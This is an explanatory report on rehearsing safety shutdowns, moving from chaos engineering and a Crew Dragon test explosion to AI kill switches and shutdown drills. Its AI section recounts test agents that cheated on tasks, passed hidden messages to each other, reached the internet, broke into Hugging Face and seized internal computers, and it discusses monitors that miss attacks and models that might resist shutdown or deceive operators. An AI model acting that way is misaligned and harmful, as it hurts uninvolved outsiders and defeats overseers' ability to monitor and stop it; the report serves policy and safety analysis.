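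Netflix's early testing tool, Chaos Monkey, shut down servers at random during working hours, when engineers were there to respond. In *Automating Chaos Experiments in Production* (2019), Ali Basiri and colleagues describe a more careful successor that keeps tests small. It sends a small share of customers to a copy of a program with an artificial fault, and an equal share to a normal copy for comparison. If noticeably fewer people in the first group manage to start a video, the tool ends the experiment and returns everyone to the normal service.

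Without a control group, engineers would have to expose many more people to a fault to see its effect. Suppose a million people an hour try to start a film, and 1% of the attempts fail. Engineers put 10,000 people in a control group and expose another 10,000 to a fault that raises their failure rate to 5%. About 500 attempts fail in the exposed group, compared with 100 in the control group, so the problem is obvious. But across the whole service, failures rise only from 10,000 to 10,400, which could be an ordinary busy hour. Exposing everyone would cause 40,000 extra failures an hour instead of 400.

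Even so, 400 people get an error because of the test. *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, a statement of the method that grew out of Netflix's work, accepts some short-term harm to customers but makes the engineers responsible for keeping it small. Amazon sells its cloud customers a similar testing tool that lets them set stop conditions, which are alarms that halt an experiment.

Meta, Facebook's owner, tests on a much larger scale, by moving all the users of a data centre elsewhere. Kaushik Veeraraghavan and colleagues explain in *Maelstrom* (2018) that the company's software moves traffic in an order that accounts for dependencies between services, while monitoring the remaining data centres and adjusting the pace to avoid overloading them. Meta had used the same software in more than 100 real data-centre outages over four years. This is good evidence that the tests are useful, because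 staff practise with the system they use in emergencies. But moving users out of a data centre gradually is gentler than a sudden power cut, and Facebook's 2021 outage began when the network between data centres failed, which the company had never rehearsed.

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many of the world's websites, had a similar gap in its testing. It had tested losing two of its three main data centres in Oregon completely, but had tested losing only part of the third. When the third lost power in November 2023, Cloudflare discovered that some important services ran only there, and customers had trouble changing their settings for much of the next two days.

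In December 2025 Cloudflare caused an outage by switching off a testing tool. The tool had stopped working properly during an urgent security update, so engineers disabled it with a switch designed to turn off faulty rules in the company's software. Nobody had used the switch on that type of rule before, and using it triggered a bug that had existed for years. Websites accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's traffic returned errors for around 25 minutes. The company had rolled out the main update gradually, but it sent the command to disable the tool to its whole network within seconds.

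An emergency off switch often has to work everywhere at once, so using it gradually would defeat its purpose. But Cloudflare could have tested it on a few servers beforehand with each type of rule, which would probably have found the bug while causing only a few errors.

### An explosion with nobody aboard

Some tests can destroy the equipment however carefully engineers run them, but the engineers can keep people away. On 20 April 2019, SpaceX prepared to fire a Crew Dragon capsule's eight escape engines, which carry astronauts away from a failing rocket, on a test stand at Cape Canaveral. The capsule had flown to the International Space Station and back the month before, without a crew. It exploded about a tenth of a second before the engines were due to light, but nobody was hurt.

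SpaceX published its preliminary findings that July. During an escape, high-pressure helium forces fuel and a liquid oxidiser into the engines. A leaking part had let some oxidiser into the helium pipes while staff were preparing the capsule. When the system pressurised, the helium drove this oxidiser into a titanium valve at high speed, and the valve broke and caught fire. Spacecraft builders had used titanium safely for decades, and SpaceX had not expected it to burn like this.

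The test caused the explosion, but the weakness already existed. If the same leak had occurred before a crewed launch and the rocket had then failed, the escape system could have killed the astronauts. SpaceX replaced the valves with discs that stay sealed until high pressure bursts them. It repeated the engine test successfully in November 2019, and astronauts first flew in a Crew Dragon in May 2020.

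The company lost a capsule that it had planned to use in another test. Leaving out the crew made little difference to realism, because astronauts have nothing to do in the tenth of a second before the engines light. Using a real capsule mattered more, since the leak was in its pipes and a test of the engines alone might have missed it. A successful escape test from the ground in 2015 had not revealed the problem either.

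### How well each safeguard works

The table also includes safeguards from earlier cases.

| Safeguard | Harm it can prevent | Evidence | Realism lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small steps, with a prediction for each | Disturbing running equipment more than expected | EBR-II's results matched the predictions as the tests became harsher | Some faults appear only at full scale |
| Automatic stop condition | A disturbance growing into an accident | Two lost seconds contributed to the EBR-I meltdown | Nobody sees what happens beyond the limit |
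| Substitute protection | Having no protection during the test | Calculations showed that EBR-II needed it at high power | Little, if it acts only when something goes wrong |
| Checking that normal protection is back | Protection left off after the test | Closed valves went unnoticed at Three Mile Island | None |
| Keeping people out of danger | Injuries | Crew Dragon; most lifeboat casualties were inside the boat | Nobody practises the dangerous part |
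| Separate test equipment | Test signals reaching the live system | Mixed: Ontario had it and still sent a false alert | The copy may lack the original's faults |
| Unmistakable labels | People taking a drill for an emergency, or the reverse | All but one of those who heard Hawaii's recording knew it was a drill | Staff know the danger isn't real |
| Two-person confirmation | One person's mistake reaching the public | Weak, and mostly from hospitals | Little, but real warnings may take longer |
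| Ready cancellation | A false alarm lasting longer than necessary | Corrections took 38 minutes in Hawaii and 108 in Ontario | None |

Much of this evidence comes from accidents in which a safeguard was missing or failed. Nobody reports the false alerts that a second officer stopped, so it is hard to say how many accidents each safeguard prevents.

NORAD responded to the 1979 false alarm by building a separate centre for testing software, away from its live warning computers. This would have stopped a simulated attack from reaching the real screens. But testing there could not have found the faulty chip that caused the June 1980 alerts, because the chip was in the live equipment. To look for a fault like that safely, staff could disconnect the outgoing lines or warn the people at the other end.

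The separation also has to be obvious to the person at the keyboard, which it wasn't in Ontario. Separate logins help, and a different desk for training would probably help more.

Labels take away surprise, which some organisers want so they can see how people react. A compromise is to tell only a few people. Since January 2025, European Union law has required many of the larger banks and other financial firms to arrange simulated cyberattacks on their live systems at least every three years. The staff who defend the systems don't know about the test, but a small control team does and can suspend it if it threatens real services. This suits a bank because its defenders respond from their desks. It would not have made the mock attack in Nairobi safe, because the people who jumped from windows there didn't know it was a drill.

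How well two-person confirmation prevents false alerts depends on whether the second person checks each request. Suppose an officer mistakenly sends a real alert in one drill out of 1,000. If a colleague independently misses the mistake one time in 1,000, a false alert gets out once in a million drills. If the colleague approves half of all requests without looking, one gets out about once in 2,000 drills. Requiring two people also makes a real warning more likely to fail. If each officer has a 2% chance of failing to act in time, requiring both raises the chance of no warning from 2% to about 4%.

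Hospitals have more experience with two-person checks, because many require a second nurse to check certain drugs. Alain Koyama and colleagues reviewed the research in 2020 and found too little evidence to conclude that two nurses make fewer mistakes than one. A later study by some of the same researchers, in a children's hospital, found that the second nurse rarely checked independently. In an alert centre, the second officer could make the check more independent by working from a different screen and saying aloud what the message will do before approving it.

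There is little reason to hold a warning drill without a cancellation ready. A cancellation can't prevent a false alert, but preparing one doesn't make the drill less realistic. It may still fail, as Google's rollback did, or staff may overlook the written procedure, as they did in Ontario. Staff can therefore practise the cancellation first, on a system that can't reach the public, and start the drill only once it has worked.

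## Have AI tests already caused harm, and who wants AI shutdowns rehearsed?

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for people to share. Hugging Face had no part in the test.

### The July 2026 break-in

OpenAI runs hacking tests to find out what its models can do and which safeguards they need. In this one, called ExploitGym, the models had 898 tasks, each of which required exploiting a software flaw. In its first statement about the incident, OpenAI (2026) said it had made the models less likely to refuse hacking requests and had left off the filters that normally block dangerous ones, to see the most the models could do. It ran the models on isolated virtual computers without direct internet access.

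The models worked as agents, meaning each carried out its task over many steps without a person directing it. They were supposed to work separately, but they found ways to leave each other messages and to reach the internet, where they looked for answers to their tasks. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves the first message for other agents |
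| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the messages and reaching the internet |
| 4 July | Heavy use by the agents knocks out an internal OpenAI service |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the service; agents reach the internet again and restart the messages |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and spread through its systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing whose model did it |
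| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and staff start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several of its services' credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials and reported the break-in to law enforcement. OpenAI later added that its agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, copied some private test data into a public dataset and used four accounts on other online services. The agents also took control of a group of research computers inside OpenAI, but OpenAI said its customers' data and services were unaffected.

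Hugging Face had trouble investigating because safety filters on the commercial AI models it tried first blocked its requests. The filters couldn't distinguish studying an attack from carrying one out. Hugging Face's staff switched to a model they could run on their own computers, and the company advised others to have one ready before an emergency.

The agents kept going partly because they rarely gave up on tasks that looked impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. Most of the agents had already got their answers by cheating, but they carried on because they had read online that the test also checked how a model found its answer. OpenAI's version had no such check, and the break-in did not improve their scores. Some agents refused to join in, and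 one wrote that the others' behaviour was "clearly unethical".

### Did the test cause the break-in?

The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Without the test, it would have had no reason to look for ExploitGym answers at Hugging Face, so the break-in counts as a failure caused by the test.

Hugging Face's security flaws existed before the test, though, and the agents had already picked up some of their behaviour in training. OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised messages had become more common during a training run that contributed to the prototype, and that the training had rewarded some of the cheating. A similar incident could therefore have started in a later training run.

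But the test also removed protections. OpenAI later measured how often a model attacked the surrounding computer systems during ExploitGym, and found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls could reduce the rate by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also had software that monitors agents' written reasoning for signs of danger as they work, but didn't run it on these tests.

OpenAI had a reason to remove the filters, since testers can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to. That reason doesn't apply to the monitoring, which wouldn't have made the agents any worse at their tasks. The engineers at EBR-II made a similar distinction when they bypassed the normal scrams but added a substitute.

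OpenAI also missed a warning. After the agents knocked out the internal service on 4 July, the security team closed the holes it knew about and the tests resumed. The leaders handling that incident didn't realise the agents had been messaging each other, although another team had seen this in May. Browns Ferry's managers were in much the same position before the 1975 fire.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. That may be too optimistic, because during the investigation the company used hindsight to tune its monitors to this kind of behaviour. An alert would also have helped only if somebody had understood it and acted, which didn't happen in May.

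Meta disclosed in early August that a model it was developing had also reached the internet and hacked someone else's system, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). Meta attributed this to a mistake in an outside testing company's setup. These cases show that AI tests can harm outsiders, but they don't show how often this happens.

### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

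OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that after the break-in, the company paused research in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access, then checked each project before letting it resume. The company also stopped one kind of training for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and it deactivated and encrypted the prototype.

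The company has since set a rule for stopping dangerous activity. Its monitoring software looks for signs such as data theft or attempts to get round safeguards, and the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting one. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. So about an hour could pass between detection and the pause, even if everyone follows the rule.

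Under this rule, staff who are unsure have to stop. A similar rule at Chernobyl would have required the staff to abandon their test when the power collapsed, unless they could show that nothing was wrong.

OpenAI's goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", but in September The Next Web (2026) reported that the process still involved people. OpenAI had also described this work in a letter to members of Congress. One of them, Representative Casar, criticised the company for omitting a log of the hack, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says*.

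An automatic shutdown would help most against an attack that lasts only minutes. The July break-in lasted for days, so people with half an hour to decide could have stopped it if they had known about it. Automation also removes the person who might notice a false alarm, like the one that made Facebook's smaller sites disconnect themselves in 2021.

Neither people nor software can respond to an attack that monitoring misses. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes how Anthropic tested the monitoring for one of its earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic ran the monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitor caught eight of the attacks every time and never caught 20 others.

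### From one account to a whole data centre

An AI shutdown can be much smaller than switching off a model for everyone. In *AI Kill Switches*, a guide that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published in November 2026, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji point out that an operator could disconnect a single chip or an entire data centre. Someone could also block one internet address or cut the connections between many. The table combines their examples with real cases and proposals.

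| What stops | Who would stop it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One request, session or agent | The business using the agent | A tool sold by MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce |
| One customer's account | The AI company | A power that a US bill would require |
| Traffic from one internet address, or from many | A network operator | An option in CSET's guide |
| One research project | The AI company | OpenAI's pauses after the July break-in |
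| A whole model | The AI company | Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June 2026 |
| One chip, or a whole data centre | The data centre's operator | A UK proposal covers whole data centres |

A broader shutdown usually disrupts more people who have nothing to do with the problem. If a criminal is misusing a public model, the company may only need to block one account. An agent that has escaped without its developer noticing is harder to stop, because several organisations may each control one of the ways to shut it down.

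Feldgoise and colleagues list what officials need to know before they order a shutdown: where the trouble is coming from, the least disruptive way to stop it, who can do that, and how to reach them. Officials also need a way to check that the shutdown worked. In July, just finding the source took days. Hugging Face could remove the intruder from its own machines, but it didn't know whom to ask to turn off the model, and OpenAI didn't yet know that the model was its own.

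### Nineteen days without Fable

The US government forced a much larger shutdown in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its model Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards. It offered Mythos 5 only to selected organisations, which used it to find weaknesses in their own software. Two days later, Amazon told officials that its researchers had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards.

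According to an Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the government phoned at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models. An official said the two sides had been talking for hours by then. The models were still running when the deadline passed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says a written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

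The shutdown took nine hours from the phone call, or a little over four and a half from the written order. Neither figure measures how fast Anthropic could withdraw a model in an emergency, because the company spent part of that time arguing against the order.

The order barred only foreign nationals from using the models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. But the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality on the spot, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, so it suspended both models for all users.

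Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable. The company's other models kept working, so customers could use those instead. The most specific complaints came from people who defend computer systems. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that more than a hundred technology executives asked the government to lift the ban, arguing that it had taken the best models away from defenders. The shutdown was also incomplete, since some early testers kept access to an older preview version of Mythos, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*.

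Some American organisations got Mythos 5 back after government approval on 26 June. Fable returned on 1 July, after 19 days. The reports describe frustration and lost security work, but no accidents or failed public services. That is only mildly reassuring, because Fable had been available for just three days before it was withdrawn, and few customers can have come to depend on it. Withdrawing a model that hospitals or banks had built into their work over a year could do far more damage.

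The two sides also disagreed about whether there had been an emergency. Anthropic said that Amazon's method had found only minor flaws, which other companies' models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but it showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, and she also thought the government had overreacted. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. If Anthropic was right, its customers lost a useful tool for nearly three weeks because of a false alarm.

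### What lawmakers have proposed

Representative Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US Congress on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in. But Lieu's draft is dated 13 July, so the break-in can't have inspired the bill's main provisions.

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. These companies would have to be able to suspend a single account, cut off all users, stop a model from running and shut it down. The homeland security secretary could order any of these steps after an incident such as a model resisting shutdown or pursuing a goal that nobody gave it. A company that disobeyed could face a fine of up to $20 million a day.

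Under the bill, officials would also consider gentler measures first, including slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. They would have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. Lieu has said that, as written, the bill would not affect open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers.

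The bill does not require companies to hold drills or test their switches. The government would check whether a shutdown had worked only after ordering a real one, so a fault could go unnoticed until an emergency. The department would also have to publish voluntary standards for shutting down AI systems, which could recommend rehearsals.

One clause might encourage testing. A company that breaks the law because of a technical defect avoids a penalty if it fixes the defect within 30 days of discovering it, so a company that finds a broken switch in a drill would have time to repair it. But a company that never looks for defects won't know of any to repair, and may also save the cost of the drill.

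The bill might not have covered the July break-in. Its definition of an incident excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system in a controlled setting to find its weaknesses). OpenAI's agents were in a structured test when they broke into Hugging Face. A lawyer could argue that the test stopped being structured once the agents reached another company's live systems. The draft doesn't settle this, so the government might have had to argue over the definition before it could order a shutdown. The exemption makes sense for tests that stay contained, since companies would otherwise have to report every bad result they were looking for. Limiting the exemption to tests that don't affect outsiders would fix the gap.

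By early September the bill was still in committee. Feldgoise and colleagues also mention Senate bill S. 5417; another House bill, from Representative Kean; and an executive order that California's governor issued on 18 September to advance work toward creating a kill switch.

A British proposal calls for practising AI shutdowns. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed it as an addition to a cybersecurity bill, with support from other Labour MPs, Conservatives, a Plaid Cymru MP and an independent. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* would allow the government to give a minister the power to shut down a data centre, or the AI systems it runs, in an emergency that posed a catastrophic risk. The House of Commons had not considered it by 3 June 2026.

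If the government created this power, it would also have to make rules for the operators of data centres used for AI. Operators would need secure channels for receiving an order, equipment for carrying it out and a review process to complete before restarting. They would also have to hold "regular emergency exercises" to make sure they could receive an order safely and carry it out. Breaking these rules would be a crime.

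The amendment doesn't say whether the exercises must be live. An operator could test the secure channel with a message marked as an exercise, and staff could talk through the remaining steps. That would show that an order can reach the right person, but checking that the equipment works would take at least a live test on part of the data centre. The duty also falls on data centre operators, though the company that developed a model might be better placed to withdraw it without disturbing anything else in the building.

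No AI company or government appears to have publicly documented a full live rehearsal of switching off a model in public use. Axios' survey of the tools that companies are building covers monitors, off switches and chips that need permission to run, but mentions no such rehearsal. Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable and OpenAI's research pauses were real shutdowns on dates that neither company had chosen. Facebook's "storms" come closer, but they test whether its services survive the loss of a data centre, not whether users can manage without an AI model.

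## Would a live AI shutdown rehearsal do more good than harm?

Suppose an AI developer shuts off its most widely used model in one country from 10 to 11 on a Tuesday morning, having announced the date weeks earlier. The order arrives through the channel that officials would use in an emergency, and the staff on duty carry it out with the real controls. Customers there switch to their backups, which might be another company's model, older software or people, until the staff restore the service at 11. Customers in other countries should notice nothing.

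This live rehearsal would disrupt far more people than blocking one account, but far fewer than shutting down a data centre.

### How bad is an hour without a model?

Existing outages of AI services give some idea of how much disruption a rehearsal would add. Outage.Report's *Is ChatGPT down?*, a tracker that relies on user complaints, counted 22 incidents in the year to 3 September 2026, averaging about an hour and totalling 22.5 hours. For Anthropic's Claude models, Outage.Report's *Is Claude down?* counted 17 incidents in the year to 24 August, averaging 49 minutes. If the developer in the example had ChatGPT's record, the rehearsal would add about 4% to the time lost to outages in a year.

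That comparison slightly understates how disruptive the rehearsal would be. In many outages some users keep their access or get through on a second try, while the rehearsal would cut off everyone in the country. But people would have weeks of notice before the rehearsal, which they don't get before an outage.

Some outages last much longer than the rehearsal would. IsAIDownNow's *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026* (2026) records 4 hours and 24 minutes of raised error rates. Tiwari's *Global AI Blackout* (2026) reports that Americans made more than 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT on 3 September. These figures show that many people noticed the outages, but they don't measure how much the outages harmed them.

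Italy's sudden ban on ChatGPT in 2023, which removed one product from one country, is a closer match to the example. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that Italian users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and publish code, were less likely to release software on the first two business days of the ban but soon recovered. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a later paper on the ban, suggests that ChatGPT may have reduced the output of less experienced programmers.

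This evidence is reassuring but old. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) points out that some of the programmers may never have used ChatGPT, and others may have got round the ban. A programmer who lost a chatbot in 2023 could also go back to writing code by hand, but a business that has since handed a whole task to an AI agent may have nobody left who knows how to do it.

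### How the hour could go wrong

Some customers won't know that they depend on the model. Writing about Anthropic's withdrawal of its Fable and Mythos models in June, the law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that companies build such models into internal tools, agents and systems that pass requests on automatically. When the model is shut off, these get error messages instead of answers. A pharmacy might discover during the rehearsal that its ordering software has been using the model to read handwritten prescriptions.

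The developer may not know about these customers either, because many of them reach the model through another company. Vercel, which gives software developers access to various models, suspended Fable for all its users in June. It told them it did not know if or when the model would return, according to devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*. An email from the developer to its own customers might not reach Vercel's users.

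The worst failures would be in essential services. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky compare a bank with a water utility in *Load-Bearing* (2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. If a model fails at the bank, a customer might get a needless fraud alert, but if an AI control system fails at the utility, the taps might run dry. They expect AI to replace workers gradually, which would leave fewer people able to step in. If they are right, both a one-hour rehearsal and an unplanned outage will become more dangerous each year.

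Customers who have a backup will all switch to it at once. Suppose the withdrawn model handles 40% of the country's AI requests and two rivals handle 30% each. If the displaced requests split evenly, each rival's load in that country rises by two-thirds. But if the country supplies only 2% of a rival's traffic, and the rival can spread the extra work across its computers worldwide, its total load rises by only 1.3%. Withdrawing the model everywhere at once would strain the rivals much more.

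Backups can also fail together. IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) reports that errors affected Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and other Claude models at once for 78 minutes. A customer using one Claude model as a backup for another would have had trouble with both. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, warns that backups that appear separate may rely on the same model or cloud service.

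Rival companies may not be independent either. On 3 September, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called this unusual, although single-service outages are common. OpenAI blamed a routing error, Anthropic blamed its infrastructure, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, reported an outage at its Memphis computing centre. SpaceXAI apologised to "impacted compute partners", but nobody has confirmed a common cause, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* leaves open whether the three companies share a dependency that outsiders can't see.

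Stopping and restarting a model could also strain the data centre. Malik (2026) reports in *AI's Volatile Power Demand Is Damaging Its Own Data Centers* that rapid swings in power use are making batteries, generators and cooling systems break down or wear out. The rehearsal might add two swings, one when the model stops at 10 and one when it restarts at 11. The developer could avoid most of this strain by giving the idle chips other work.

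The shutdown order itself could do harm if it reached someone who didn't know about the rehearsal. A contractor might withdraw the model worldwide. A bank that saw a forwarded copy might think the model was attacking its customers and disconnect other systems to protect itself.

The opposite mistake, taking a real order for a drill, could be worse. The written order that Anthropic received in June gave no details of the government's security concern. Anthropic obeyed it, though it said it believed the matter was a misunderstanding. A duty officer who had already handled ten practice orders might mistake a similarly vague message for another drill. A real emergency is unlikely to begin during the rehearsal by chance. If the yearly chance of one is 1%, the chance of it beginning in a particular hour is about one in 900,000. However, an attacker could read the announcement and choose that hour.

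At 11 the staff have to bring the model back, which may be harder than removing it. On 29 September, errors on Claude began at 14:00 UTC, and engineers had dealt with them by 14:36. But a second fault then stopped many people from signing in or starting a new chat. Anthropic asked anyone still signed in not to sign out, according to Claude Status' *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude API* (2026). Most services had recovered by 14:59. A similar fault in the rehearsal could make the one-hour shutdown last several hours.

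The developer can't restore everyone's access alone. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) reports that the US government lifted its order on 30 June and that Fable returned the next day. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that this was on platforms Anthropic controlled. Customers who use a model through another company have to wait for that company to switch it back on.

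Missing safeguards would be harder to notice than missing access. People complain when they can't log in, but if staff restored the model without its filters against dangerous requests, it would seem to work normally and few would complain. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends treating restoring a service and restoring trust in it as separate goals. In the example, the developer could test the model with requests it should refuse before letting any customers back in.

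Finally, users could lose work or care. After the September outage, Anthropic warned that some messages sent during that hour might not have been saved. An outage on 1 December affected both ordinary chats and Dots, OpenAI's personal agents (Schenck, 2026, *OpenAI confirms ChatGPT service disruption. Here's what's happening*). An agent that stops halfway through a task can cause more trouble than a lost chat. For example, it might pay for a flight, stop before recording the booking, and buy a second ticket when it restarts.

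Harm to patients is the hardest to estimate. A clinic might use the model to check prescriptions for dangerous combinations, and a tired doctor might miss one while it is off. Outage trackers count minutes of downtime and complaints, so they would not show this harm. The organisers could exempt hospitals, but then the hospitals would not find out whether they could cope without the model. A hospital could instead block its own access for an hour on a day when it has extra staff.

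### What could a rehearsal reveal?

Shutting off the model would expose dependencies that no survey could find, because people can't report dependencies they don't know about. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, the lawyer Nikki Bhargava says that large companies don't always know when AI functions in their suppliers' products are turned on. A company might list 40 uses of a model in its inventory, then find during the rehearsal that 43 stop working.

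The staff would also learn how long each step takes. The official with the order may have a former employee's phone number, and the engineer who answers may lack permission to remove a model from a single country. If a shutdown planned for ten minutes takes fifty, the staff have found a serious problem, since many attacks could do their damage in that time. They would learn, too, whether the model restarts properly and how many customers can reconnect at once.

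A scheduled rehearsal would reveal less about who would decide to stop a model. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research centre at Berkeley, told Hall that people might have to decide before they had all the information. On the Tuesday in the example, everyone already knows the decision. Officials could practise making such a decision by meeting to argue over incomplete evidence of an invented attack, without cutting off anyone's access.

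In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues at Brown University (2026) asked whether American officials could stop a dangerous AI system by cutting off its electricity. They concluded that neither federal nor state officials could do so quickly within the law, a weakness of the kind that a government would want to discover early.

Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that electricity law doesn't provide for suddenly disconnecting a building because of what its computers are doing to people far away. A court might eventually order a disconnection, but by then the system could have copied itself elsewhere.

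Even a fast order might not work, because data centres can keep running on backup power after losing their connection to the grid, as they did in two recent events. The US Department of Energy relied on this ability in July 2026, when it told data centres on the East Coast to use their generators during a heatwave so that homes could have more power for air conditioning, according to *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* (Hale, 2026).

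Colgan and colleagues treat a power cut as the last of six steps. The first two columns of the table summarise the steps, and the last column shows what the one-hour rehearsal would add.

| Step | Why it might fail | Would the rehearsal test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the problem | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely | No, since there is nothing to notice |
| Disconnect the system or cancel its passwords | It has accounts that nobody knows about | No |
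| The developer stops the model | Copies are running on other people's computers | Yes, for the developer's own copies |
| The data centre's operator shuts it down | The operator refuses, can't be reached or has been hacked | No, though staff could check the phone numbers |
| Officials make network companies cut it off | They miss one connection, or their legal powers are unclear | No |
| Officials cut the power | Backup power takes over, or the system uses computers abroad | No |

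So the rehearsal would mainly test one of the six steps, and it would not have found the weakness in the sixth. Colgan and colleagues found the legal gap without shutting anything down, and the two grid failures had already shown what the backup power could do. This supports looking for weaknesses early, but gives little reason to do it with a live rehearsal.

Colgan and colleagues also describe an emergency in which a model's developer could do very little. A mid-sized company licenses the model, adapts it for hacking and runs it on rented computers. The agent breaks into hospitals and utilities, and sends its owner false records that show nothing wrong. The original developer has no control over the agent, which would still be running even if the developer had passed every rehearsal and withdrawn its own public model from every country.

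### How an AI model differs from a reactor

An AI developer can usually restore a model after a shutdown test, whereas the staff at Chernobyl could not undo their test once the scram had set off the power surge. Google's engineers recovered from their database test within an hour even though the rollback failed. Instead of starting with a whole country, an AI developer could refuse 1% of requests for five minutes, restore service, fix whatever broke and then try 5%. The EBR-II team worked up to its full test in the same way.

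However, a test result for an AI service goes out of date faster than one that depends on a reactor's physics. EBR-II's metal fuel would expand with heat in 1987 just as it had in 1986. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, and by 23 November its status page listed Fable 5.2. By then, the developer may also have changed its login system, and customers may have connected the model to dozens of new tools, so a model that staff could withdraw safely in June might be much harder to withdraw in November.

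Cloudflare's off switch triggered an old bug the first time engineers used it on a different type of rule. A developer would need to repeat at least part of the rehearsal after any major change, so the total cost would be higher than that of one rehearsal.

The other difference is that an AI system might resist being shut down. A sprinkler test is informative because a fire won't deliberately disable the sprinklers. If a model stops during a planned shutdown, that shows only that the controls work when the model does nothing to prevent it. A misbehaving system might already have copied itself, stolen passwords or sent its operators false data.

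Colgan and colleagues list four reasons why the earlier steps might fail: the developer is unwilling to act, the developer is unable to act, the system has turned the developer's tools against it, or people can't agree in time that there is an emergency. If each had an independent 10% chance, all four would occur together in one emergency out of 10,000. But a capable system could try to bring about all four, for example by deceiving the people who would give the order. A series of successful rehearsals with a cooperative model provides almost no evidence about that risk.

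Somebody also has to correct the faults a rehearsal exposes, such as a bad contact list. At Chernobyl, a fault in the control rods had been found before the accident but not corrected.

### Should developers do it?

Supporters can argue that people will eventually lose the model for an hour anyway, and that it is better for this to happen when engineers are at their desks and customers are ready. An unplanned outage teaches staff to restore a service, but they also need practice in stopping it deliberately. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that companies have little incentive to use a kill switch, because stopping a system has commercial and operational costs. Staff who have shut down a model once and seen the business survive may hesitate less in an emergency.

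One argument against a live rehearsal is that outages already reveal many hidden dependencies without any extra disruption. A developer could ask its customers after each outage what had stopped working. This would help, but many outages leave part of the service running, so some dependencies would stay hidden. Customers would also be relying mostly on memory, since few people take notes while hurrying to get back to work.

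The best case for stopping short of a full shutdown is that staff can test most of the same things separately. Officials can send an order clearly labelled as practice. Engineers can try the controls on a copy of the model, then on 1% of requests. Each customer can block its own access at a time that suits it and see what breaks. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, advises organisations to plan for a shutdown, and such a test would show whether their plans work. After these tests, a full hour's shutdown would mainly test what happens when everyone switches to a backup at the same time and then returns together.

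That remaining part could still matter a great deal, since Facebook's 2021 outage began with a large failure the company had never rehearsed. Voluntary tests may also miss the customers who have prepared least, since they are probably the least likely to volunteer.

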